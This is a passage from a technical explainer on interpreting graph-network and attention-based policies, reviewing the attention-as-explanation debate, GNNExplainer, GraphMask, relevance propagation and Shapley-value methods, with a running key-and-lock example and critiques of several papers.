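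Next, they changed a trained network's attention weights and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the output unchanged at 0.01. Such substitutes existed for many texts in every dataset. They were much harder to find for medical records that the network had classified as showing diabetes, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

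We can do the same with the lamp, the key and the lock. If we change their weights from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.733, 0 and 0.267, the key no longer has any weight, but the score of "unlock door" is still 1.6. So we can't work out from the score which weights produced it. Jain and Wallace argue that it is misleading to present one set of weights as the reason for a prediction when a very different set would give the same result.

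Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search had too much freedom. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. A network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others, and the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four stricter tests:

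- **Equal weights.** They trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. On a news task, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so attention was hardly needed. On the diabetes task, it was 0.706 and 0.775.
- **Random restarts.** They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. They varied little for short film reviews, but a lot for records without diabetes, where Jain and Wallace's substitutes therefore look less remarkable.
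- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search for a similar change in the predictions.
- **Guiding a simpler network.** They fed attention weights into a network that processed each word without its context, to see whether the weights were useful elsewhere.

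The table gives the F1 scores for the last test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. Attention weights clearly reflect something about which words matter for the task, but that doesn't show which words the original network depended on. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that adversaries exist and say this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

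I think both sides are partly right. If substitute weights produce the same output, we can't identify the weights from the output alone, but this doesn't show that the original weights are wrong. A player may have used a brass key even if an iron one would also have opened the door. To find out whether a heavily weighted fact influenced an action, we have to remove the fact and see whether the action changes.

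### Removing the heavily weighted inputs

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this with text classifiers that had five or ten possible answers. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. This is the same as deleting the lamp in the example above. It tests only whether the weights identify the vectors that matter to the attention layer, an easier task than identifying the words that matter to the whole network.

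Removing the vector with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. The factor α_j/(1 − α_j) in the removal formula grows with the weight, which gives a reason to expect this. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues similarly that, in models that combine images and text, a larger weight lets more of the signal from an image region through, so attention can help predict the effect of removing that region.

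But in the networks that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the answer in only about 9% to 14% of cases, even though most texts had few sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contained enough information to decide the answer on its own.

They then removed vectors one after another until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking by the gradient of each attention weight needed fewer removals than ranking by the weight itself in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In networks without such an encoder, ranking by weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

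Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measure how far an attention ranking is off. They find the word whose removal lowers the network's confidence most, then count the words a reader has to check, in order of attention, before reaching it. They also add up the attention weight of the words ranked above it. In our example, the most influential fact by this test is the key, which a reader would reach second, after a fact with 0.70 of the weight.

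The encoder weakens the connection between a word and its vector. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that when an LSTM is trained only to classify texts, nothing in the training makes it keep each word's own information in that word's vector. The attention weight then applies to a vector that may contain little information about the word at that position. They tried several remedies, such as penalizing the distance between a word's original vector and its vector after the LSTM, and report that these make attention a more credible explanation.

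Graph networks mix facts in the same way. After one layer, the key's node also describes its neighbours, so a large second-layer weight on that node could reflect information about the lock. The problem should be smallest for an agent that applies a single attention layer directly to separate facts. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty could also be applied to nodes, but this requires retraining the agent.

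### The part of the weights that affects the output

The number of substitute weights depends on how many inputs there are and how much of their sum the network uses. In the last example, we kept only the score of "unlock door" fixed, so the key's weight could fall to zero. If we also require the score of "take lamp" to stay at 1.2, the only possible weights are the original 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

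Suppose attention takes a weighted sum of n input vectors, each with d numbers. A new set of weights must sum to one and keep each of the d numbers in the weighted sum the same, which makes d + 1 conditions on n weights. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can always change without affecting anything later in the network.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose removing this ineffective part. They split the weights into a component that affects the sum and one that doesn't, and keep only the first, which they call efficient attention. All sets of weights that produce the same sum then reduce to the same efficient attention. On four of the text datasets from the earlier dispute, replacing the weights with their efficient version barely changed the predictions. On three of these datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversarial weights also gave nearly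 the same predictions as the originals after this reduction.

They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, so that it can still be read as a set of proportions, but this is false. Suppose three inputs have weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and contents 1, −1 and 0. The only changes to the weights that preserve both their sum and the weighted total of the contents are multiples of (1, 1, −2). Removing that component gives weights of about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33, which still sum to one and produce a total of 0.97, even though the second is negative.

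Efficient attention doesn't solve the problem of content either. If we consider only the score of "unlock door", the efficient weights happen to equal the original 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the lamp still has the largest weight even though it contributes nothing to that score.

How much this argument matters depends on the agent's design. SHA-KG is an extreme case because at each position it mixes just four numbers, one per sub-graph. If those are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then equal weights of 0.25 give 2.5, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent would act identically with either set, but a chart of its attention would look different. When a node has five neighbours and vectors of 32 numbers, normally no other set of weights gives exactly the same result. Different weights could still lead to the same action, because the later layers may discard the difference.

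### Tests on agents

Most of this evidence comes from text classifiers built before 2025, and their exact error rates can't be transferred to agents. But an agent that mixes vectors with softmax weights has the same problems with content, sign and bypasses, because the arithmetic is the same. Its weights cover several actions, just as a classifier's cover several labels. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that researchers need to intervene on a model to learn what its parts do. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) similarly calls attention weights a natural first layer of attribution for graph policies that search for new physical theories, but not a reliable explanation on their own. It also notes that nobody has yet reported such attributions for these policies.

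Some work on agents uses the word "attention" for something other than attention weights. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports how much attention several Atari agents give to each object. These are presumably saliency scores, because one of the agents is DQN, whose standard network has no attention layer. Two of the agents gave a lot of attention to the bricks in *Breakout*, and they lost nearly all their reward when the researchers changed the bricks' colour during training. That supports the scores for bricks, but it isn't evidence about attention weights.

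Kailas and colleagues tested attention weights as scores for the messages between simulated robots, in teams of three, four or five. The robots had to reach separate goals, pass through a narrow gap in formation, or find a landmark together. In the first task, each robot could observe only its own position, velocity and goal, so it depended on messages to avoid the others. Every policy had a single GATv2 layer, so there were no paths through several layers to account for.

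They compared these scores with two explainers, GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which search for the edges that matter to a trained network's output. On delta fidelity, GNNExplainer did best, attention came second and GraphMask was usually last. On unfaithfulness, attention was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and worse in the other four. So for these policies the weights contained information about which messages mattered, though a separate search usually found more. Training the policies to concentrate their attention moved attention ahead of GNNExplainer.

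The comparison is flawed because it doesn't control for the total size of each method's scores. Kailas and colleagues used each score as the fraction of an edge to keep, so an edge with a weight of 0.2 had a fifth of its strength when they kept the explanation and four fifths when they removed it. Since the attention weights into each robot sum to one, attention always keeps a third of the total edge strength in a team of three and a fifth in a team of five, counting each robot's link to itself. GNNExplainer's scores have no fixed total, so it can keep more. Some of its lead on delta fidelity could come from this difference, and scaling both sets of scores to the same total before the test would show how much.

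## Finding the part of the graph a trained policy depends on

The simplest way to find out what a trained policy depends on is to delete one fact at a time, which takes n + 1 runs for a graph with n facts. In the running example, the key and the lock each score 0.8, which counts their joint effect twice. In the two-key version, each key scores 0.

An *erasure search* avoids overlooking both keys by looking for the largest set of facts that can be deleted without changing the output. With one key, it deletes the lamp and keeps the key and the lock. With two keys, it keeps one, but the choice between brass and iron is arbitrary. The number of sets doubles with every extra fact, so for larger graphs researchers replace the search with gradient descent on a *mask*, which gives each edge a number controlling how much of it the network receives.

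### A soft mask for one decision

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, learn a separate mask for each output they want to explain. The mask is soft, meaning that its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so an edge can be half present. They start from the mutual information between the network's answer Y and a sub-graph G_S:

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The network is already trained, so H(Y) is fixed, and the best sub-graph is the one that leaves the network's output least uncertain. Taken literally, this is the wrong goal for explaining an action, because a sub-graph that made the agent certain to wait would score as well as one that made it certain to unlock the door.

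In practice, Ying and colleagues use a loss that names the answer. For a policy and a chosen action a, it becomes

$$L(M) = -\ln \pi(a \mid A \odot \sigma(M)) + \lambda \sum \sigma(M)$$

where A is the matrix of edges, M holds one learned number per edge, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The second term charges λ for every edge that the mask keeps, and a further term (left out here) pushes the values towards 0 or 1. In a knowledge graph, each relation between two nodes needs its own entry.

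To apply this to the door, we have to assume how the agent responds to a partly present fact. Let k and l be the mask values of the key and the lock, and assume the agent chooses "unlock door" with probability 0.1 + 0.8kl. Let λ be 0.1.

| Facts kept | Probability | −ln(probability) | Size charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, lock, lamp | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.3 | 0.405 |
| Key, lock | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.2 | 0.305 |
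| Key | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.1 | 2.403 |
| None | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The best mask assigns 1 to the key and the lock and 0 to the lamp. These values select a set of facts but don't measure the size of each fact's effect, so they aren't comparable to the removal scores of 0.8.

With two keys, the loss is 0.305 if the mask keeps both and 0.205 if it keeps one. If the probability is 0.9 − 0.8(1 − b)(1 − i), where b and i are the mask values of the brass and iron keys, gradient descent raises whichever key started slightly higher to 1 and lowers the other to 0. The starting values therefore decide which key is kept, although the result could be mistaken for evidence that the agent relied on that particular key. Repeating the procedure from several random starts would reveal this, because the key that is kept would change.

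Ying and colleagues run 100 to 300 steps of gradient descent for each explanation, then drop edges below a threshold. When the output describes a whole graph, they also keep only the largest connected piece. This suits molecules, but it could ruin an explanation of the door, because the key fact and the lock fact share no node in the knowledge graph and keeping one connected piece would discard one of them.

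GNNExplainer can also mask node features. Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn from other nodes, because setting them to zero would miss cases where zero is informative, as it is for the network-defence agent's malicious-files flag. The same feature mask applies to every node in the explanation, so it could show that the flag mattered to the defence agent, but not on which host.

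GNNExplainer was tested on graphs where planted shapes, such as houses and grids, determined the right labels. It identified the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives, which were gradients and attention weights averaged over layers. GATT's results showed that this averaging is a weak way to use attention.

### A hard mask trained on many states

A soft mask can leave an edge at 0.2, which still lets a fifth of its message through, and later layers may amplify it. GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed for language tasks, aims for a yes-or-no decision on every edge in every layer. It replaces the message m from node u to node v with

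$$\tilde m_{uv} = z_{uv}\, m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\, b$$

where the gate z_uv is 0 or 1 and b is a learned substitute message, one per layer. The substitute is there because graph networks can become unstable when a node suddenly has fewer neighbours.

A small neural network sets each gate from the message and the current vectors of the two nodes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train this network on many examples to keep as few edges as possible while holding the change in the model's output below a tolerance of 0.03. Gradient descent can't directly optimize a gate that jumps from 0 to 1, so during training they draw each gate from a distribution that can produce exact zeros and ones as well as values in between. In their experiments, the gates ended up close to 0 or 1.

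For an agent, the training examples would be states recorded during play. Each training step takes at most twice as long as one for the original model. Explaining a new decision takes two passes, one to compute the gates and one to check that the masked graph gives the same output. GNNExplainer has no training stage, but it runs a new optimization for every decision.

Training on many examples also guards against what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call *hindsight bias*. When the answer is already known, a search can find a tiny sub-graph that happens to produce it, even if the network used much more. They demonstrated this with a network that predicts whether edges of one colour outnumber edges of another in a star-shaped graph. The network was always right, so it must have used every edge of those two colours.

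| Method | Share of selected edges that were relevant | Share of relevant edges selected |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100% |

Suppose a graph has four black edges, two blue and three green, and the network must decide whether black edges outnumber blue ones. A single black edge is enough for a "yes", so the first three methods tend to keep one black edge and discard the rest. That edge is the least the network needs to output "yes", but it explains little about how the network compared the counts. Testing both kinds of fidelity would reveal the problem here. Keeping only that edge preserves the answer, but so does deleting it, since three black edges still outnumber two blue ones. Deleting all six black and blue edges changes the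 answer.

The gate's limited input also helps with the two keys. In the first layer, the gate for (player, has, brass key) receives no information about the iron key. If the recorded states include enough cases where the player has only one key, the gate has to keep both facts. But if the two keys always appear together, it can learn to drop the brass key every time, which makes the explanation as arbitrary as GNNExplainer's.

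Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of people and things across documents. GraphMask discarded 73% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. The next table compares how the two explainers' scores were distributed across the layers with the accuracy after deleting all the edges in one layer.

| Layer | Accuracy without its edges | Share of GNNExplainer's scores | Share of GraphMask's scores |
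|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 4.3% | 51.6% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 11.9% | 28.8% |
| Top | 52.0% | 83.8% | 19.6% |

GraphMask's order matches the effects of deletion, and GNNExplainer's order is the reverse. The size of the effects is harder to interpret. Masking every edge in all three layers removes all the information the graph carries, and it left an accuracy of 45.2%. Deleting the bottom layer's edges did more damage than that, some of it probably because the network was given an unfamiliar input.

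GraphMask can discard a fact that the agent depends on if the fact is so common that the substitute message already supplies it. Suppose the door is locked in nearly every recorded state. The substitute can then come to resemble the usual message from a locked door, and the gate can discard the lock fact with little effect on the agent's output, even though the agent would behave differently if the door were unlocked. Swapping (door, is, locked) for (door, is, unlocked) would show whether the agent ignores the fact or depends on it.

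GraphMask's results also vary somewhat between training runs. Agreement across five runs on each language model was between 0.65 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical selections and 0 means chance-level agreement.

### What the mask has to preserve

Both methods need a measure of how much the output has changed, and a policy allows several reasonable ones. GNNExplainer's loss depends only on the probability of the chosen action, so a mask scores better if it raises that probability above its original value. Suppose an agent unlocks a door even though a nearby enemy lowers the probability of doing so from 0.95 to 0.6. The best mask removes the enemy because the action is more likely without it, so the explanation includes the facts that favour the action but omits the one that counts against it. A loss that penalizes any change from 0.6 would keep the enemy.

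The result changes again when all the action probabilities are compared. In the three-action version of the example, removing the lamp changes only the probabilities of "take lamp" and "wait", and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the lamp is 0.136. In a set of similar states, GraphMask's gates would have to keep the lamp under a tolerance of 0.03 on that divergence, but could drop it under a tolerance on the probability of unlocking alone. Using the divergence explains the policy's whole response to the state, while using only the unlocking probability explains why the agent unlocked the door.

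Robot controllers usually sample continuous actions, such as a force, from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a mask changes only the mean, the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.005 when σ is 1, because actions sampled with σ = 1 vary by much more than 0.1 anyway. The squared error between the means is 0.01 in both cases.

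Lee and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning to Explain Solutions of Optimal Control Problems*, used GNNExplainer with squared error to explain single control actions. Their network chooses how fast to feed a chemical reactor at 20 points in time. They trained it to imitate a conventional solver, without reinforcement learning, but the explanation task is the same. The graph has a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. One explanation took 1,000 steps of gradient descent and about two seconds.

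For the first action in one test problem, the top five edges included the limits on how quickly the feed rate may rise and fall. Only the limit on falling constrained the solver's solution, yet the limit on rising ranked higher. Two other edges in the top five belonged to the last few time points, which seems odd in an explanation of the first action. Lee and Mitrai suggest that these rankings may result from the network's averaging over all nodes or from a poor local solution to the mask problem.

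The graph's design is another possible explanation. The paper's 10,000 problems all have the same variables and constraints and differ only in their numbers, so the network was never trained on a graph with an edge missing. The feature scores have the same weakness. The upper bound and the limit on the rate of change were among the most important features, but the paper's formulas rescale both to constants that are the same in every problem. Masking a constant can change the output only by giving the network a value that the feature never had in training. The scores therefore can't show that the network used a particular problem's limits.

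At two seconds per action, examining one puzzling action is quick, but an episode of 500 actions would take about 17 minutes. For small graphs, removing facts directly may be just as practical. With 30 triples, deleting each fact alone and each pair of facts takes 466 runs, including one on the full graph, which is enough to find both the key-and-lock pattern and the two-key pattern without any optimization.

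### Passing an action's score back through the network

Relevance propagation needs neither deletion nor a search. It starts with the output's score and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. If unit i contributes z_ij to the total z_j at unit j, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where R_j is the relevance that unit j has to pass on. A unit with a relevance of 8 whose inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. In a graph network, the messages arriving at a node are contributions of this kind, so the rule carries relevance back along the edges. A small constant in the denominator prevents enormous scores when z_j is close to zero.

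The method takes one forward and one backward pass per action, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that its scores depend on how the network carries out a calculation as well as on the result. For example, let b and i be 1 if the player has the brass or the iron key, respectively, and 0 otherwise, and suppose a network computes "has at least one key" as max(0, b − i) + i. When the player has both keys, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so all the relevance goes to the iron key. A second network could compute max(0, i − b) + b, which would give all the relevance to the brass key. The two networks have the same output for every input, so no experiment on the inputs could distinguish them. Relevance propagation also needs suitable rules for each type of layer, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that graph networks with attention take considerable extra engineering.

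*Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022) applied the method to two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a cheetah with one front leg and one back leg. *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains* (Taghian, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version. Each robot's state is a graph of its body parts, with their positions and velocities, and the policy outputs a mean torque for each of six joints. Taghian Jazi propagated each torque back to the body parts separately, then averaged the scores over 20 episodes for each of ten trained agents.

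The torso received the highest score for nearly every torque on both robots. This makes sense, since the reward depends on the torso's forward speed. On the cheetah, the back thigh came second.

To check the scores, Taghian Jazi trained new agents that each couldn't sense one of the parts. Consistent with the scores, hiding the cheetah's torso or back thigh hurt learning most, and the walker learned nothing when it couldn't sense its torso. But the cheetah's front foot scored higher than its effect on learning justified, and the walker's left leg scored lower. In a second check, new agents trained with one joint disabled. The walker's left thigh joint had a high score, but agents that couldn't move it did better than agents with all joints working.

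These checks measure how much a new agent needs a part, not how much the explained agent used it. A new agent can learn to infer a hidden joint's position from the others. The new agents also had fully connected networks instead of graph networks. Taghian Jazi chose these to show that the results didn't depend on the type of network, but they make the comparison with the explained policy even less direct. To test the scores themselves, an investigator could give the original agent a joint reading from another moment and measure how much each torque changes.

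Averaging over time steps can also hide a part's influence. Torques can be positive or negative, and the thesis's procedure adds up the relevance scores with their signs. If a part accounts for a torque of +0.8 in half the time steps and −0.8 in the other half, its average is 0, although it controlled the joint throughout. Such cancellation is likely because a running robot swings its legs back and forth. Averaging absolute values would avoid it, and explaining a single action requires no average.

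*Explaining Graph-based Decision Learning for Autonomous Exploration in Unknown Environments* scores parts of the state for a robot that chooses where to go next on a graph of possible destinations. The project turns these scores into "importance subgraphs", which it presents as causal effects among the nodes. It validates them with correlations, the reduction in uncertainty about nodes, and navigation performance. But correlations can arise because nodes tend to change together, and good navigation shows only that the robot explores well. Supporting the causal claim would require changing the highlighted nodes and checking whether the robot picks a different destination.

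### Three explainers and nine robot teams

Kailas and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of explainers on policies trained by reinforcement learning. They score whole messages between robots, so a high score for the message from robot 2 to robot 1 doesn't show whether robot 1 needed to know its teammate's position, velocity or goal.

They trained policies for teams of three, four and five with and without a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights. The new training loss is

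$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

where L_PPO is the loss of the standard training method, proximal policy optimization. Entropy is highest when a robot spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to a single robot. The weight λ was 10 for navigating to separate goals and 50 for the other two tasks, passing through a gap and finding a landmark. For each setting they ran 50 episodes, and they used significance tests that corrected for the number of comparisons.

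Without the penalty, GNNExplainer generally did best and GraphMask worst. The table shows what the penalty changed.

| Explainer | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Mixed |
| Attention weights | Better on every measure, and now best overall |
| GraphMask | Better negative fidelity and unfaithfulness, worse positive fidelity, delta fidelity about the same |

The ranking was similar partway through training. When policies trained on small navigation teams controlled larger ones, attention's advantage over GNNExplainer shrank, and each method sometimes did better than the other. Kailas and colleagues suggest that the penalty concentrates attention less reliably for team sizes that the policy hasn't seen.

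They attribute GraphMask's poor results to its hard choice between keeping and dropping each edge, since a robot may depend a little on every teammate. The way they used GraphMask may also have contributed. They describe it as a search for the smallest adequate sub-graph and don't mention training its gates on many states. If they fitted it to each graph separately, it lost its protection against hindsight bias and could easily have missed a policy's dependence on several teammates, as in the task of counting coloured edges.

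The penalty had little consistent effect on success, but the robots often took longer.

| Task | Team size | Success rate, without → with penalty | Average steps, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate goals | 3 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 48 → 49 |
| Separate goals | 4 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 61 → 64 |
| Separate goals | 5 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 201 → 176 |
| Gap | 3 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 45 → 49 |
| Gap | 4 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 120 → 120 |
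| Gap | 5 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 85 → 100 |
| Landmark | 3 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 112 → 145 |
| Landmark | 4 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 95 → 135 |
| Landmark | 5 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 113 → 109 |

Kailas and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces performance little or not at all. That holds for success rates, but the teams of three and four took 29% and 42% longer to find the landmark. In the gap task, the share of episodes without a collision between robots rose from 0.30 to 0.69 for teams of three and fell from 0.58 to 0.32 for teams of four. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the number of steps varied a lot between episodes and repeating episodes doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

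They do suggest that the penalized policies behave differently. Because the penalty changes the policy being explained, a better score afterwards doesn't mean that anyone understands the original policy better. A designer can add the penalty before training a new agent, but an investigator can't use it to explain what an existing agent did, because the retrained agent might have acted for other reasons.

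### Why the penalty helps

Kailas and colleagues offer a theory of why concentrated attention makes a better explanation. They measure the distance between the attention-weighted graph and its complement, in which each edge has strength 1 − α:

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

For a team of three, D is 3 if every robot attends equally to all three and 9 if every robot attends to just one. Equal attention gives the smallest possible D and the highest entropy. From this they conclude that lowering entropy increases D, and they expect a larger D to improve both kinds of fidelity.

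The first step doesn't follow, because two quantities can be at opposite extremes at the same point without moving in opposite directions everywhere else. If none of a robot's weights exceeds one half, each term equals 1 − 2α and the robot's N terms add up to N − 2, so D grows only when one weight exceeds one half. The table shows this for three robots that all use the same weights.

| Weights | Entropy per robot | D | Signal kept |
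|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.950 | 4.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Entropy falls by more than a third from the first row to the third, but D doesn't change. From the second row to the third, both fall. Kailas and colleagues note that D is flat close to even attention, which is why they penalize entropy directly. But the flat region extends well beyond near-even attention. In a team of five, a robot could ignore three of its five inputs and still be in that region.

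The last column suggests a simpler reason for the improvement, since the fidelity tests use the attention weights as the mask. If the mask scales messages that the attention layer has already multiplied by α, and all the messages have the same content, the explanation keeps a share Σα² of the total signal. With even attention in a team of three, the explanation keeps one third of the signal and its complement keeps two thirds, so the explanation is bound to do badly on delta fidelity. The explanation's share rises to 1 as attention concentrates on one message. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the arithmetic of the test, even if the weights have become no better at ranking the messages.

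The penalty might also help less in policies with more than one attention layer, because concentrating each layer's weights separately wouldn't show which path through the layers mattered.

Because these policies have a single layer, each robot's action depends only on the messages that reach it directly. A robot receives at most five, including its own, which gives at most 32 possible sets to keep. An investigator can run the policy on every set and find the best hard mask without gradient descent. This would show whether GraphMask did badly because hard masks can't describe these policies or because it failed to find a good one.

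## Dividing the credit among facts with Shapley values

An investigator who runs a policy on every subset of its inputs, as could be done for a small robot team, can also use the results to divide an action's probability among those inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such divisions in 1953, as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a third of the credit despite the difference in seats.

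### The average over every order

Suppose we reveal the facts of a state one at a time, in random order, and credit each fact with the change in the action's probability when it appears. A fact's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If F is the set of n facts and v(C) is the probability when only the facts in C are known, the value of fact i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

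The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in C come before i. The removal table gives four cases for the key in the running example.

| Facts revealed before the key | Share of orders | Change when the key appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lock | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| Lamp | 1/6 | 0 |
| Lock and lamp | 1/3 | 0.8 |

The key's value is 0.8/6 + 0.8/3 = 0.4. The lock also gets 0.4, and the lamp gets 0 because it never changes the probability. With a brass key and an iron key, whichever comes first in an order raises the probability by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.4.

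Removing one fact at a time gave the key and the lock 0.8 each and the two interchangeable keys 0 each, although each pair accounts for a change of 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.4 for each fact in both cases, so they add up to 0.8. But someone who sees only these values can't tell whether losing one of the two facts would stop the agent. The two cases differ in the pair's interaction, which is the probability with both facts, minus the probabilities with each one alone, plus the probability with neither. The interaction is 0.8 for the key and the lock and −0.8 for the two keys.

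Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole change, so Σφ_i = v(F) − v(∅).
- **Linearity:** if an agent follows policy v with probability α and policy w otherwise, each score is the same mixture, αφ_i(v) + (1 − α)φ_i(w).
- **Symmetry:** if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every C that contains neither fact, then φ_i = φ_j.
- **Nullity:** if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C) for every C, then φ_i = 0.

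Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the 0.8 equally among the key, the lock and the lamp satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but gives the irrelevant lamp 0.267. Nullity rules this out by giving irrelevant facts no credit. Whether a fact is irrelevant depends on v, and the axioms determine only how to divide v, not how to choose it.

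### Two vehicles that make the same turns

Beechey and colleagues developed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). To explain an action, they treat the features of the state as players and set v(C) to the action's average probability over the visited states that match the known features in C. They define separate games to explain expected return and predicted return.

Their road-sign example shows how much the credits depend on v. Two vehicles obey a sign that reads "right, 10 miles". The first reads only the arrow and turns at random if the arrow is hidden. The second can use either half of the sign and turns at random only if it sees neither. The table gives the probability of turning right and the resulting credits.

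| Vehicle | Both halves | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the arrow | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Uses either half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The vehicles behave identically whenever the sign is complete, so the difference in credit comes entirely from what they do when part of it is missing. SVERL doesn't measure that behavior. In its averages, either half of the sign is enough to determine the turn, so each half gets 0.25 for any vehicle that makes these two turns, including one that never reads the distance.

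The other two games produce different credits for the same sign. At the second junction, where the sign reads "left, 2 miles", a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so the expected return is 9 with the sign and 4 without it. SVERL splits the difference of 5 equally, crediting each half of the sign with 2.5. In the prediction game, the predicted return rises only from 8.5 to 9, so each half gets 0.25. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, SVERL divides up the mean action instead of a probability, but the paper includes no worked example.

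The largest environment in the paper is a version of Minesweeper with two mines on a 4-by-4 grid. It has 16 features, one per square, and about 175,000 states, which is close to the limit for exact calculation. The agent opens square (4,2) and then square (4,4), and square (4,2) gets the most credit for both moves. Beechey and colleagues explain that only the clue on this square reveals where the second mine is. This can explain the credit for the second move but not the first, when the square was still closed and showed no clue. Its credit for the first move more likely arises because the agent can open only closed squares. This fits another calculation in the paper, in which, for both states, a square being closed raised the probability that the agent would open it.

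It is easy to find a reasonable explanation for a set of credits. For example, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* accidentally swapped the credits for a taxi's x and y coordinates, then interpreted the swapped numbers. The later paper corrected the mistake.

Averaging the credits over many states doesn't show which features matter in general, either. Beechey and colleagues prove that if the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it, every feature's average credit for an action is exactly zero. The credits measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and those departures cancel out.

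### Credit for a fact the policy never reads

SVERL averages over states that fit the known facts, which is called *conditional* averaging. SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, uses *marginal* averaging, which averages the results of substitution over many random states.

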